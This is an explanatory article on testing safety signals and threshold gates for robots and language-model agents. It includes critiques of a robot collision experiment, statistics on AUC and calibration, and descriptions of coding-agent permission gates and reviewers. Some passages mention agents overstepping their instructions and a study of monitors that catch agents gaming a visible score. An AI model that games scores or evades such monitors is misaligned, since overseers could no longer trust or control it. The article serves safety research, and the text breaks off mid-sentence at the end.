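# Checking safety signals before deployment in robots and language models

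## What a safety signal is and how a gate uses it

A safety signal is a number that should be higher when a machine-learning system is more likely to fail or do harm. Software computes it before or during operation from the system's internals, from sensors, or with a second model that checks the first one's output. Engineers set a threshold above which a robot brakes, a chatbot refuses, or a command waits for a person's approval. This works only if the number rises before the failures that matter. Some signals barely rise, and a name like "uncertainty" or "risk" is no guide to whether a signal does. The methods for testing this before deployment come from robotics, aviation, medical statistics and work on language models, fields that often use different words for the same quantity.

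### A robot and a coding agent

Suppose a wheeled robot is crossing a room full of shelves and people. Several times a second, its software computes a risk score between 0 and 1. When the score goes above 0.5, the robot brakes to prevent a failure, which here means a collision.

Another example is a coding agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files on a programmer's machine. Before each command runs, a guard program gives it a risk score. Commands with low scores run immediately, and those with high scores wait for a human to approve or reject them. The failure here is a command that does damage nobody asked for, such as deleting a shared database.

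A gate is a rule that turns the signal into an action. It compares the signal with a set value, the operating threshold, and fires when the signal is too high. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) write this rule for robots as η > γ, where η is the sum of an uncertainty score over the last few moments and γ is the threshold. Their system raises an alarm only when two such conditions hold at once, one for unfamiliar observations and one for high entropy in the planned actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applies the same kind of rule to a coding agent, scoring each action *a* from 0 to 100 and letting it run without a human only if the score s(a) is below the threshold θ.

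Gates on coding agents are already in wide use. Anthropic made one the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans from August 14, 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI has a similar gate for its Codex agent, documented in its *Auto-review*. In both, a second model does the routine reviewing and a human is the fallback. Claude Code brings the user back in after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Neither company describes an explicit number that the gate compares with a threshold. The reviewing model approves or denies each action, and its instructions determine how strict it is. Anthropic instructs its first filter to "err on the side of blocking", and rewording that instruction has roughly the same effect as changing θ in Turan's guard.

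### From signal to outcome

When a safety signal rises above a set threshold, the gate triggers an intervention, which may or may not improve the outcome. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers document, for each condition they monitor, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event.

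Whether a safety signal prevents a collision can depend on how early it arrives. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop, or 1.4 metres if its software takes 0.2 seconds to react. In the second case, a score that predicts collisions perfectly, but only once the obstacle is 1.2 metres away, comes too late to prevent any of them.

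In the coding example, the human reviewer can fail to stop a dangerous command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, and in each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, so a guard that sent every dangerous command to reviewers like these would stop about one in seven. The company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Careful engineers may well do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has a product to promote.

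Checking whether a safety signal and its gate work requires an outcome label, which records what happened, such as whether there was a collision or damage. A robot simulator produces this label automatically. Labelling an agent's commands takes judgement, and judgements differ. Turan had three language-model personas label the same 125 agent actions by risk, as a stand-in for human reviewers, and they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

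Labels are harder to get once the gate is live. If the robot brakes and no collision follows, the alarm may have been false, or the braking may have prevented a collision. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an alarm is not false just because an intervention prevented the failure, so counting false alarms requires labels from an independent source.

A log of the gate's own decisions can't fill that role. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may act freely, and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The gate therefore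 seldom interrupts anyone, but we would need labels to know how many of the 713 approved actions did harm and whether the 7 denied ones would have.

### Where the number comes from

Many signals come from inside the model. A robot may plan with a learned model that predicts the results of its actions, and the usual signal there is ensemble disagreement. Engineers train several such models, have each predict the result of the same action, and measure how much the predictions differ. The survey *World Models* (2026) explains that a large difference suggests the models are extrapolating beyond their training data.

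For a language model, the simplest counterpart is token entropy. At each step, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 1 bit when it is split equally between two tokens. *LProp* (2026) defines token entropy as the average of this value over all positions in the answer.

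These numbers measure the model's confidence, which may not match its accuracy. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), Qwen 0.5B, a very small language model, answered D to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. Five new samples from the same model gave D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy, which is calculated by grouping answers by meaning and taking the entropy over the groups, was 1.92 bits. Both measures are internal and are called uncertainty, but only semantic entropy indicated that the answer might be wrong.

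Unfamiliar input is another common warning sign. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on detecting runways from landing aircraft, distinguish monitoring for unfamiliar input from monitoring for model errors. A model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error.

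An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers that its layers pass along. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's layers hold, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces their move into safety monitoring. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, to detect conversations in which a bad answer could have serious consequences. The probes used about a millionth of the computation that a second language model would need to read the same text. Probes only partly fit the internal category because they read activations but learn what to predict from labels, which in this study came mostly from another language model, GPT-4o.

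Other signals measure the world and don't depend on how confident the model is. The robot's lidar, a laser rangefinder, gives the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the risk goes up as the distance shrinks. A unit test runs the agent's code and checks whether the result is right. Lidar can miss glass, and a test covers only the behaviour someone thought to test.

That independence can matter a lot. In a case from *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), an agent had to search a website for young cats in Seattle, but the location field already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent typed "Seattle, WA" after that text instead of replacing it, submitted the combined string, and then kept retyping until the environment ended the run at step 16. Each typing action was well formed, and a failure predictor built on the model's confidence never crossed its threshold, even though the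 repetition was obvious from the list of actions.

When no direct measurement is available in time, engineers can train a classifier on past outcomes. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) does this for a simulated robot by training a small neural network on records of earlier collisions to predict the chance of a collision at each step. Wang compares this network to the reward models that language-model developers train on labelled outputs, lidar to unit tests, and ensemble disagreement to token entropy. These comparisons are analogies, since all of Wang's experiments are on control tasks. Such a classifier needs examples of failure, which can be dangerous to produce with a physical robot, so Römer and colleagues calibrated their gate on successful runs alone.

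### A gate or a penalty

A gate leaves the system alone until the signal crosses the threshold. The same number can instead go into the objective that the system optimises, as a penalty. Wang's robot compares many candidate routes and takes the one with the lowest cost

C(τ) = d(τ) + λ·R(τ),

where τ is a route, d the distance to the goal that remains at its end, R the risk signal along the way, and λ a weight that the designer picks. Suppose route A ends 2 metres from the goal with a risk of 0.5, and route B ends 3 metres away with a risk of 0.1. At λ = 1 the costs are 2.5 and 3.1, so the robot takes A. At λ = 5 they are 4.5 and 3.5, and it takes B. A gate with its threshold at 0.6 would not have fired on either route.

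During training, the penalty is subtracted from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a), where r is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, u is the model's uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A well-known example is *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. In its benchmarks, penalties based on ensemble disagreement or on the models' predicted variance led to significantly more task reward than no penalty, but this is weak evidence that disagreement tracks harm. Plan2Explore, another method that *World Models* covers, adds the same disagreement to the reward as a bonus, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar states so that it can learn about them.

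A gate depends only on the order of the scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring them and the threshold doesn't change which cases the gate fires on. A penalty depends on the size of the scores, because λ converts units of signal into metres or points of reward. A penalty also acts on every decision, so the planner favours routes where R is small, even if it is small by mistake. An error in the score affects a gate only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold.

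### Measuring a signal against outcomes

Take five labelled cases from the robot's log. Two ended in collisions, and their scores were 0.9 and 0.4. Three were harmless, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The true positive rate is the share of failures on which the gate fires, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. Both depend on the operating threshold:

| Operating threshold | Gate fires on | True positive rate | False positive rate |
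| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.7 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 2/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.2 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |

Gates in real use involve the same trade-off. Claude Code's auto mode runs a quick, strict filter first, then a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. Anthropic reports that the slower review cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions. It also cut the true positive rate from about 93% to 83% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

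The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) describes the ranking without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random harmless case, an interpretation that *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* gives for medical risk scores. We can compute it by hand by pairing every failure with every harmless case, which makes six pairs here, and finding the fraction in which the failure scores higher. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three harmless cases, and the failure at 0.4 scores higher than the ones at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.7. The failure scores higher in 5 of the 6 pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means that failures tend to score lower than harmless cases.

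Correlation is the other common measure. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the score and the label (1 for a failure, 0 for a harmless case) follow a straight line. For the five cases, it is about 0.49. Squaring the scores or having a smaller share of failures in the sample changes this coefficient but not the AUC.

Scores are well calibrated if they work as probabilities. In the example from *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, 30% of the cases to which a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% risk turn out to be failures. A good ranking does not guarantee calibration. Dividing all five of the robot's scores by ten would leave the AUC at 0.83, but a gate at 0.5 would no longer fire.

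Calibration matters whenever a rule treats the score as a true probability. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent hands a task to a human when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold, which depends on the cost of an error and the cost of the human's time. The theorem behind that threshold assumes perfect calibration, which real scores often lack. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested allow-or-block style decisions on six datasets and found that naive ways of picking a threshold exceeded the risk target in roughly half of the settings. They conclude that deployment decisions need more than a score that merely looks like a probability.

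Finally, the base rate is the share of all cases that are failures. It is 40% in the five-case example, far higher than it should be for any deployed robot. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the conversations were high-stakes, and their best probe caught 43% of those at a false positive rate of 1%. In 10,000 conversations with that even split, the probe would raise 2,150 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 were high-stakes, the same probe at the same threshold would raise about 4 correct alarms and 100 false ones.

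### The checklist and its two thresholds

Checking a signal before trusting it comes down to five steps (Wang has published a four-step version):

1. Label: define the failure that matters and record, case by case, whether it happened.
2. Test: check whether failures score higher than harmless cases on a held-out set, meaning labelled cases that nobody used to build or tune the signal.
3. Set the threshold: choose the signal value at which the system acts.
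4. Test the intervention: find out whether acting at that value reduces failures, and what it costs.
5. Monitor: after deployment, watch for drift, which is a change in the inputs, in the system, or in the link between signal and outcome.

The check on the held-out set is the admission test. The admission threshold is the minimum strength of association, measured as an AUC or a correlation, that a signal must show before anyone may use it. The operating threshold, which is easily confused with it, applies to each new case and is in the units of the signal itself. For example, a team might require an AUC of at least 0.65 and then have the robot brake at a score of 0.35. The signal in the five-case example passes that admission test with an AUC of 0.83, but that AUC doesn't determine whether the robot should brake at 0.35 or 0.8. That choice depends on how bad a collision is compared with a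 needless stop, and on how often each would happen.

A signal can also pass admission easily but have no operating threshold that suits the job. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues selected had a mean AUC above 0.95 on their development data, which would satisfy almost any admission threshold. But at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe missed more than half of the high-stakes conversations. They judge it unsuitable for use on its own where a false positive directly affects a user. They suggest using it as a first filter at a false positive rate of 20 to 40%, where a false alarm only triggers a second check by a more expensive model.

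## A four-step checklist and the robot experiment behind it

Wang published the four-step checklist in 2026, in a short paper for a workshop at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The workshop was about training systems on measurable real-world results. ICML's *RLxF*, the workshop announcement, lists energy use, latency and economic return as examples. Wang measured a simulated robot's collisions. The robot had more collisions when its planner avoided uncertainty, and far fewer when its planner avoided obstacles. Wang derives the checklist from that contrast.

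### The robot and its planner

The robot drives around a square arena, 10 metres on each side, with eight fixed round obstacles and four that move at up to 0.6 metres per second and bounce off the walls. It has to reach a goal at least 4 metres from where it starts. It receives distances from 32 lidar beams with a range of 5 metres, the position of the goal relative to itself, and a noisy reading of its own velocity, but no reading of how the obstacles are moving. Each run, or episode, ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something or takes 200 steps.

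Wang trained four world models, which predict the results of the robot's actions, on the same 200 recorded episodes. The "Residual" model adds a learned correction to a simple physics formula, and the "Pure Learned" model doesn't use the formula. The third, an RSSM (recurrent state-space model), carries a memory from one step to the next. The fourth is an ensemble of three Residual models.

The planner works the same way with each of them. At every step, it generates 50 random sequences of ten actions and uses the world model to predict where each would take the robot. It scores each sequence by adding the remaining distance to the goal, λ times the risk R, and a small penalty for large actions. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest score, then plans again. At λ = 0, the score has no term for obstacles.

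Wang tried four versions of the risk term R:

- **Uncertainty:** how much the members of the ensemble disagree about the route. For a single model, Wang approximated this by making 20 predictions with random parts of the network switched off.
- **Minimum lidar:** the shortest distance to an obstacle anywhere along the route, with a minus sign so that closer costs more.
- **Time-to-collision:** the number of steps before the route comes within 0.4 metres of an obstacle, also with a minus sign.
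- **Collision predictor:** a small neural network that Wang trained on about 50,000 recorded states and actions, each labelled by whether the next step was a collision.

The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. Each figure comes from 200 episodes, with the same starting positions and obstacle layouts throughout.

| Risk weight λ | Uncertainty | Minimum lidar | Time-to-collision | Collision predictor |
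| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 34 | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| AUC of the signal | 0.60 | 1.00 | not reported | 0.97 |

Wang draws three principles from these numbers. Designers should base risk signals on real-world outcomes rather than on a model's internal state. They should test any candidate signal against those outcomes before using it. When no direct measurement is available, they should train a predictor on past outcomes.

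### Why uncertainty missed the obstacles

Wang found that the ensemble's disagreement was highest in open parts of the arena, where training data was sparse and small differences between the models could grow. It was low near obstacles the robot had already been tracking, because their next positions were easy to predict, even though those obstacles could still be in the robot's way.

Wang measured this by correlating uncertainty with closeness to the nearest obstacle across about 50,000 states that the robot visited. The correlation was 0.108 overall, 0.04 in the open, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. According to Wang, the penalty pushed the robot out of uncertain open space and into narrow gaps, where the moving obstacles were predictable and close.

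This may be right, but the correlations only weakly support it. A value of −0.06 is close to zero, and the overall value is slightly positive, although Wang describes uncertainty as anti-correlated with closeness to obstacles. It is also unclear which states count as "near". Wang defines closeness as minus the lidar distance, which can never be positive, but the two "near" groups contain states where it exceeds 0.8. A simpler explanation also fits. A penalty unrelated to obstacles still makes the robot take detours, and a robot that spends longer among moving obstacles has more chances to hit one. Episode lengths would help distinguish the two explanations, but Wang doesn't report them.

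A more accurate world model did little to fix the problem in this arena. The RSSM had half the squared prediction error of the Pure Learned model, but its collision rate was only slightly lower, at 12% of episodes compared with 14%. The ensemble was also more accurate than the Pure Learned model, yet the robot collided in 38% of episodes when using it.

This is partly because a planner only compares routes. If the model overestimates every route's score by the same amount, the best route stays the best. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) derives this for a simple model of planning, and reports that errors shared by all candidates made up about half of the squared error on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) compared two variants of the predictions across 16 combinations of world model and task. In six of them, the variant with more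 error led to better physical decisions.

It also matters which errors a model makes. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026; a different Wang) built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the world, and six of them, such as the colour of a light, have no effect on the task. Two models of this world differed by only 1% in total error, but the one whose errors fell on the irrelevant numbers succeeded 97% of the time and the other 37%. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers. Nearly all of these were artificial models with noise added on purpose. Among the seven that had learned from data, neither kind of error reliably ranked the models by success.

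Ensemble disagreement estimates prediction error. If a model's total error is only weakly related to the quality of its plans, a good estimate of that error will be too, and its link to collisions is even less direct.

### The four steps

Wang gives the checklist for any signal that a team wants to use as a penalty or as a reward:

1. Compute the correlation between the signal and the outcome on a held-out set of labelled cases. For a yes-or-no outcome, the AUC will do instead.
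2. Reject the signal if the absolute value of the correlation is below 0.3, or if the AUC is below 0.65.
3. If the signal passes, use the smallest λ that meets the safety target. A larger one keeps the robot from its goal without making it any safer.
4. While the system runs, keep computing the AUC against outcomes as they become known. If it gets worse, fall back to a more directly measured signal, such as the distance from a sensor or the result of a verifier.

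The uncertainty signal fails the second step on both counts, with a correlation of 0.108 and an AUC of 0.60.

As an example of the third step, suppose the target is that at most 15% of episodes end in a collision. Minimum lidar and time-to-collision meet it at λ = 1, the collision predictor needs λ = 5, and uncertainty never meets it. Only minimum lidar meets a target of 5%. Wang tried no values between 0 and 1 or between 1 and 5, so the smallest sufficient weights may be lower.

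The third step requires testing whether acting on the signal helps, because a team has to run the robot with the penalty switched on and count the collisions to know whether it meets the target. The list has no separate step for this test.

### A signal can pass and still do harm

The uncertainty signal had an AUC of 0.60, which is above chance, so states that led to collisions tended to have slightly higher uncertainty than states that didn't. Collisions were still more frequent when uncertainty was penalised, so a positive association does not guarantee that a penalty will help. An AUC of 0.60 is too low to pass, as Wang would point out, but the experiment does not show that the problem stops at 0.65.

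A made-up example shows how it could continue. The robot has two routes to choose from on an open floor and two in a narrow passage:

| Place | Route | Uncertainty | Collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open floor | Left | 0.2 | No |
| Open floor | Right | 0.3 | No |
| Narrow passage | Left | 0.6 | No |
| Narrow passage | Right | 0.5 | Yes |

The one collision has a higher score than two of the three harmless cases, so the AUC is 0.67. The correlation is 0.37, and the signal passes Wang's second step on either measure. But when the robot is in the passage and both routes get it equally close to the goal, a planner that penalises uncertainty takes the right-hand route and crashes.

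A gate with its threshold at 0.45 would have stopped the robot on both routes through the passage, preventing the collision but also causing one needless stop. The same signal is useful as a gate but harmful as a penalty. An AUC that pools cases from different places measures how well the signal separates dangerous places from safe ones, which is most of what a gate requires. A planner chooses between routes from its current position, so the more relevant test for a penalty is to compare candidates from the same starting point and check whether the more dangerous ones score higher.

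Wang's correlation of 0.108 can't show this, because Wang averaged the uncertainty in each state over 20 different actions. Averaging removes the differences between actions, which the planner responds to. The first step of the checklist also requires a correlation between uncertainty and the outcome, which here is whether a collision happened, but Wang's figure relates uncertainty to closeness to obstacles.

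The absolute-value rule has a simpler flaw. It passes a signal with a correlation of −0.8, even though such a signal tends to fall as danger rises. With lidar, an engineer could easily reverse the signal by accident. Wang puts a minus sign in front of the distance so that closer obstacles get a larger penalty. If an engineer forgot the sign, the signal would still pass, and the planner would be rewarded for driving close to obstacles. The signal would fail the AUC version of the rule, because a reversed signal has an AUC near 0. The simplest fix is to drop the absolute value and require a correlation of at least +0.3.

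Wang does not derive either cutoff. A signal can pass one and fail the other when failures are rare, because the base rate affects correlation but not AUC.

### How strong the evidence is

The best result in the table, the drop from 26% to 1% with minimum lidar, is less surprising than it looks. The simulator counts a collision when the robot comes within 5 centimetres of an obstacle's edge. The distance to the nearest obstacle nearly defines that event, so an AUC of 1.00 was almost guaranteed. To compute this distance along a planned route, Wang's software also uses a map of where the obstacles currently are, while the planner at λ = 0 has no obstacle term. The result shows that a robot hits fewer things when its planner uses their locations. Robot controllers have used such distances for a long time, as Wang acknowledges.

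The collision predictor had to learn from past crashes which states are dangerous. It reduced collisions from 26% to 14%, a drop of slightly less than half, although Wang writes that it cut them "by an order of magnitude".

The harm from the uncertainty penalty is also less certain than the paper suggests. Of 200 episodes, 52 ended in a collision without the penalty and 68 with it at λ = 5. If we treat these as two independent samples, then

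z = (0.34 − 0.26) / √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 1.75,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. That falls short of the usual 1.96 and 0.05. The samples weren't independent, because Wang used the same layouts for both, and a paired test can be more sensitive. Here it would reach significance if the outcome changed in no more than 66 of the 200 layouts, a number that Wang doesn't give. The paired test in the paper compares uncertainty with the collision predictor at λ = 5, and that difference (34% against 14%) is clear, with p below 0.0001.

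There is good evidence that the uncertainty penalty did much worse than the predictor, and it probably also did worse than no penalty. The intermediate value of 30% at λ = 1 is consistent with a real increase. About 515 independent episodes per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 26% to 34%. Wang's whole comparison of signals took around eight hours on one graphics card, so running these episodes would take little compute.

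Wang also claims that AUC predicts how well a signal will work as a penalty. Three signals have an AUC, and their order matches the order of their collision rates, but three signals would line up by chance one time in six. The differences in AUC also don't closely match the differences in collision rate. Minimum lidar and the predictor differ by 0.03 in AUC, but one left 1% of episodes ending in a collision and the other 14%. Time-to-collision, at 11%, could have added a fourth point, but it has no AUC.

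Two more gaps make the table hard to interpret. Wang doesn't say how often the robot reached its goal under each penalty. At λ = 5, the lidar term outweighs the goal whenever an obstacle is within 0.7 metres, and a robot that stays back will avoid most collisions without reaching its goal. Wang also doesn't name the world model used for the table. The table's 26% collision rate without a penalty matches none of the four models in the earlier comparison, which had rates of 12%, 38%, 18% and 14%.

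### Where uncertainty penalties do work

Wang limits the claim to tasks where the system can't observe everything that matters and where the cost jumps at a boundary, such as the edge of an obstacle. In fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics, Wang expects uncertainty penalties to behave more sensibly. Wang also writes that removing the hidden obstacle motion, the sharp collision penalty or the moving obstacles makes the problem go away, and cites a set of robustness studies as support. Those studies vary the planner, the amount of data, the form of the input and the task, but none removes these three features one at a time or repeats the test of the uncertainty penalty. The evidence that the penalty does harm comes from a single simulated arena.

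The penalty is an established technique in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, then trains inside a learned world model. Training tends to favour actions for which the model predicts better results than they would really produce, and the policy fails in the real world.

*MOPO* answered this in 2020 with a guarantee. Suppose that u(s,a) is never smaller than the model's true prediction error for action *a* in state *s*. Then, for any policy, the total reward it earns in reality is at least

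the sum over time of r(s,a) − λu(s,a) inside the model,

with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. A policy that still looks good after the penalty is at least that good in the real world. The required λ can be large. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, one version of the proof gives λ = γ/(1 − γ) = 99. In practice nobody has a u that is certain to exceed the true error. *MOPO* uses the largest spread that any model in the ensemble predicts, admits that this has no guarantee, and leaves λ to the user. The penalty still raised the average score in 11 of 12 benchmark settings.

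Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used something closer to a gate. Wherever they can't vouch for the model's accuracy, the simulated agent enters a state called HALT, which it can't leave and where the reward is very low, so the policy learns to stay where the model is reliable. Their method had the best results in 12 of 20 benchmark configurations, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

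*MOPO*'s guarantee covers total reward, so it covers collisions if the reward includes a deduction for them. The cost in Wang's planner included only distance to the goal and effort, so an uncertainty penalty could at best protect the robot from misjudging how close to the goal it would get. I think this explains Wang's result at least as well as the argument about open space does. It also suggests adding a collision term to the cost before adding the uncertainty penalty, an experiment Wang didn't run.

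Some evidence suggests that this combination works. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal D to walk inside a learned model, with a reward that deducts points for unwanted knee contacts and a penalty, weighted by λ, on the model's uncertainty. When λ was 0.5 or less, the policy did well in the model, but outside it the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk at all. At λ = 1 it walked well, and at 2 or more it mostly stood still. In this experiment the penalty was associated with fewer collisions, but only within a narrow range of weights. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduced the training setup and found the same trade-off. Raising λ lowered the policy's reward in the learned model but brought it closer to the reward in a physics simulator.

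An uncertainty penalty can also help for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave several of these methods a perfect world model, which reduced the uncertainty penalties to zero. The methods failed completely in most environments, although a perfect model should have given their best performance. Sims and colleagues trace the failure to simulating only a few steps at a time. Some states can only come up at the last step, so the system never learns what follows from them, and its estimates of their value can grow without limit. In their account, the penalties had mostly been keeping policies away from these states, and errors in the world model were a smaller problem than researchers had assumed. If so, the good benchmark scores of 2020 don't even show that uncertainty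 tracks the errors that mattered.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a neural network predicts the probability of a collision from the robot's state, its camera or sensor input and its planned actions. The planner adds a penalty based on how uncertain the network is about that probability. Like ensemble disagreement, this signal comes from inside a model, but it measures uncertainty about the collision itself. In simulation, it gave a better trade-off between safety and task performance than adding a fixed amount of caution everywhere. This suggests that Wang's first principle, which warns against internal signals in general, is too broad, and that what the model is uncertain about matters more than whether the signal is internal.

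### The step to language models

Wang argues that the same principles apply to language models. Wang extends the earlier pairings, such as ensemble disagreement with token entropy, by matching the world model to the base language model and the collision label to a label for harm or hallucination. On this mapping, token entropy is not a safety signal by default, and developers should check a verifier or content classifier against real harm labels before using it as a reward. Wang notes that developers routinely train reward models on labelled outcomes but more often leave the check before use implicit.

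The advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the robot experiment. But Wang also calls the principles "structurally necessary" wherever hidden variables matter, including in language models, though the evidence comes only from control tasks. The explanation for the robot's failure relies on details of the arena, such as obstacles that become predictable once the robot has tracked them. Language models may have a similar problem, since they can assign high confidence to a common misconception. Researchers would have to measure this, and the results could differ between factual errors and harmful instructions.

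The comparison between lidar and unit tests is the weakest part of the mapping. The robot can compute its distance to an obstacle for every route before it moves, and that distance almost completely determines whether it will crash. A unit test comes fairly close to this for code. But no instrument can measure in advance how close a language model is to causing harm when it answers a medical question or issues a command that might delete the wrong files. Most signals for language models will resemble the collision predictor, with which the robot still crashed in 14% of episodes.

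A direct counterpart of Wang's experiment would be easy to run with a language model. The model would write 50 answers to each prompt, and a selector would choose the answer with the highest usefulness score after subtracting λ times its token entropy. Researchers would count the wrong or harmful answers selected at λ = 0, 1 and 5, then repeat the count with a verifier's score and with a trained classifier in place of entropy. Because all 50 answers respond to the same prompt, this would test whether a signal can rank the options the system has to choose between.

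## Testing whether a signal tracks the outcome

Checking whether failures score higher than harmless cases takes only a few lines of code. But the result means little if the team labelled or divided the cases badly, so the admission test starts with the data.

### Labels

Where possible, a label should record the failure itself rather than a stand-in such as the distance from obstacles in Wang's correlation. With language-model agents, a team must also decide whether to count unsuccessful attempts at harm. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests monitors on agents that can cheat by manipulating a visible score. It counts an episode as positive if the agent used a known trick, whether or not the score went up, because the monitor is meant to flag the attempt. It reports results for successful tricks separately.

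The harmless cases should be chosen with the same care. Some agents in that study do badly at the task without cheating. If the harmless cases were all successes, a monitor that flags any bad work could get a high AUC. The study therefore compares the false positive rate on honest failures with the rate on successes.

Labels also need a time window. A signal can do well on next-step labels like Wang's even if it rises only when it is too late to brake. The earlier robot, which needs 1.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, needs its alarm at least 0.7 seconds before impact. To test a signal for that robot, the team should use only scores from before that point. *Physical AI* defines lead time as the interval between the alarm and the failure, so measuring it requires recording when both happened.

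A label can also cover a whole episode. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure as not completing the task, so it needs no failure criteria for each time step, and it reports how early a detector fires as a separate result. This works if the detector's output is also reduced to one result per episode. If a team instead copies the label to every moment, the scoring penalizes the signal for staying low while the robot was still doing fine. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) marks the start of each failure as the last time the robot drops the object or the time by which a set share of successful runs had reached a stage that the failing run never reaches, whichever is earlier. It excludes frames from before that point when fitting the monitor.

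Labels for language models usually require a judge. *DRIFT* (2026), a method for detecting false answers, rejects string matching as unreliable and uses GPT-4o to compare each answer with a reference answer. Such judges also make mistakes. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had one language model reword instructions for a robot and another confirm that the meaning was the same. One author then checked 240 approved rewordings and found that 78 (32%) changed the task. Excluding those 78 left the paper's estimates of how much rewording reduces the robot's performance within their original 95% intervals, so a high error rate doesn't always change the conclusion.

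When failures are rare, even a low error rate can. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are failures. A judge recognises 90 of them but also labels 2% of the 9,900 harmless cases as failures, which adds 198. More than two thirds of the 288 labelled failures are then harmless. If the mistakes are unrelated to the signal,

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5),

where a is the share of labelled failures that are really harmless, and b is the share of labelled harmless cases that are really failures. Here a is 0.69 and b is 0.001, so a signal with a true AUC of 0.90 would come out at 0.62 and fail Wang's cutoff of 0.65. If a person rechecked only the 288 labelled failures, the measured AUC would return to almost 0.90.

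Labelling mistakes that correlate with the signal can make it look better than it is. If the same language model supplies both the signal and the labels, a single error can raise a harmless case's score and also label it a failure.

### Splitting the data

Two lidar readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If a team assigns individual moments to the training and held-out sets at random, most held-out moments will have a near-copy in the training set, and a classifier can score well on them by memorising the training data. Wang measured the collision predictor's AUC of 0.97 with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Wang doesn't say whether all the moments from one episode went into the same part, and if they didn't, 0.97 may be too high.

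The solution is to keep each group of related data on the same side of the split. For a robot, a group is at least an episode. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) grouped coding agents' attempts by task. The right group depends on what will be new after deployment. The data should be split by user for a chatbot that will meet new users, and by building for a robot that will move to new buildings.

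Grouping also affects how much evidence there is. The moments in an episode share the same goal and obstacles, so 50,000 of them tell us less than 50,000 separate situations would. A standard correction from survey statistics is

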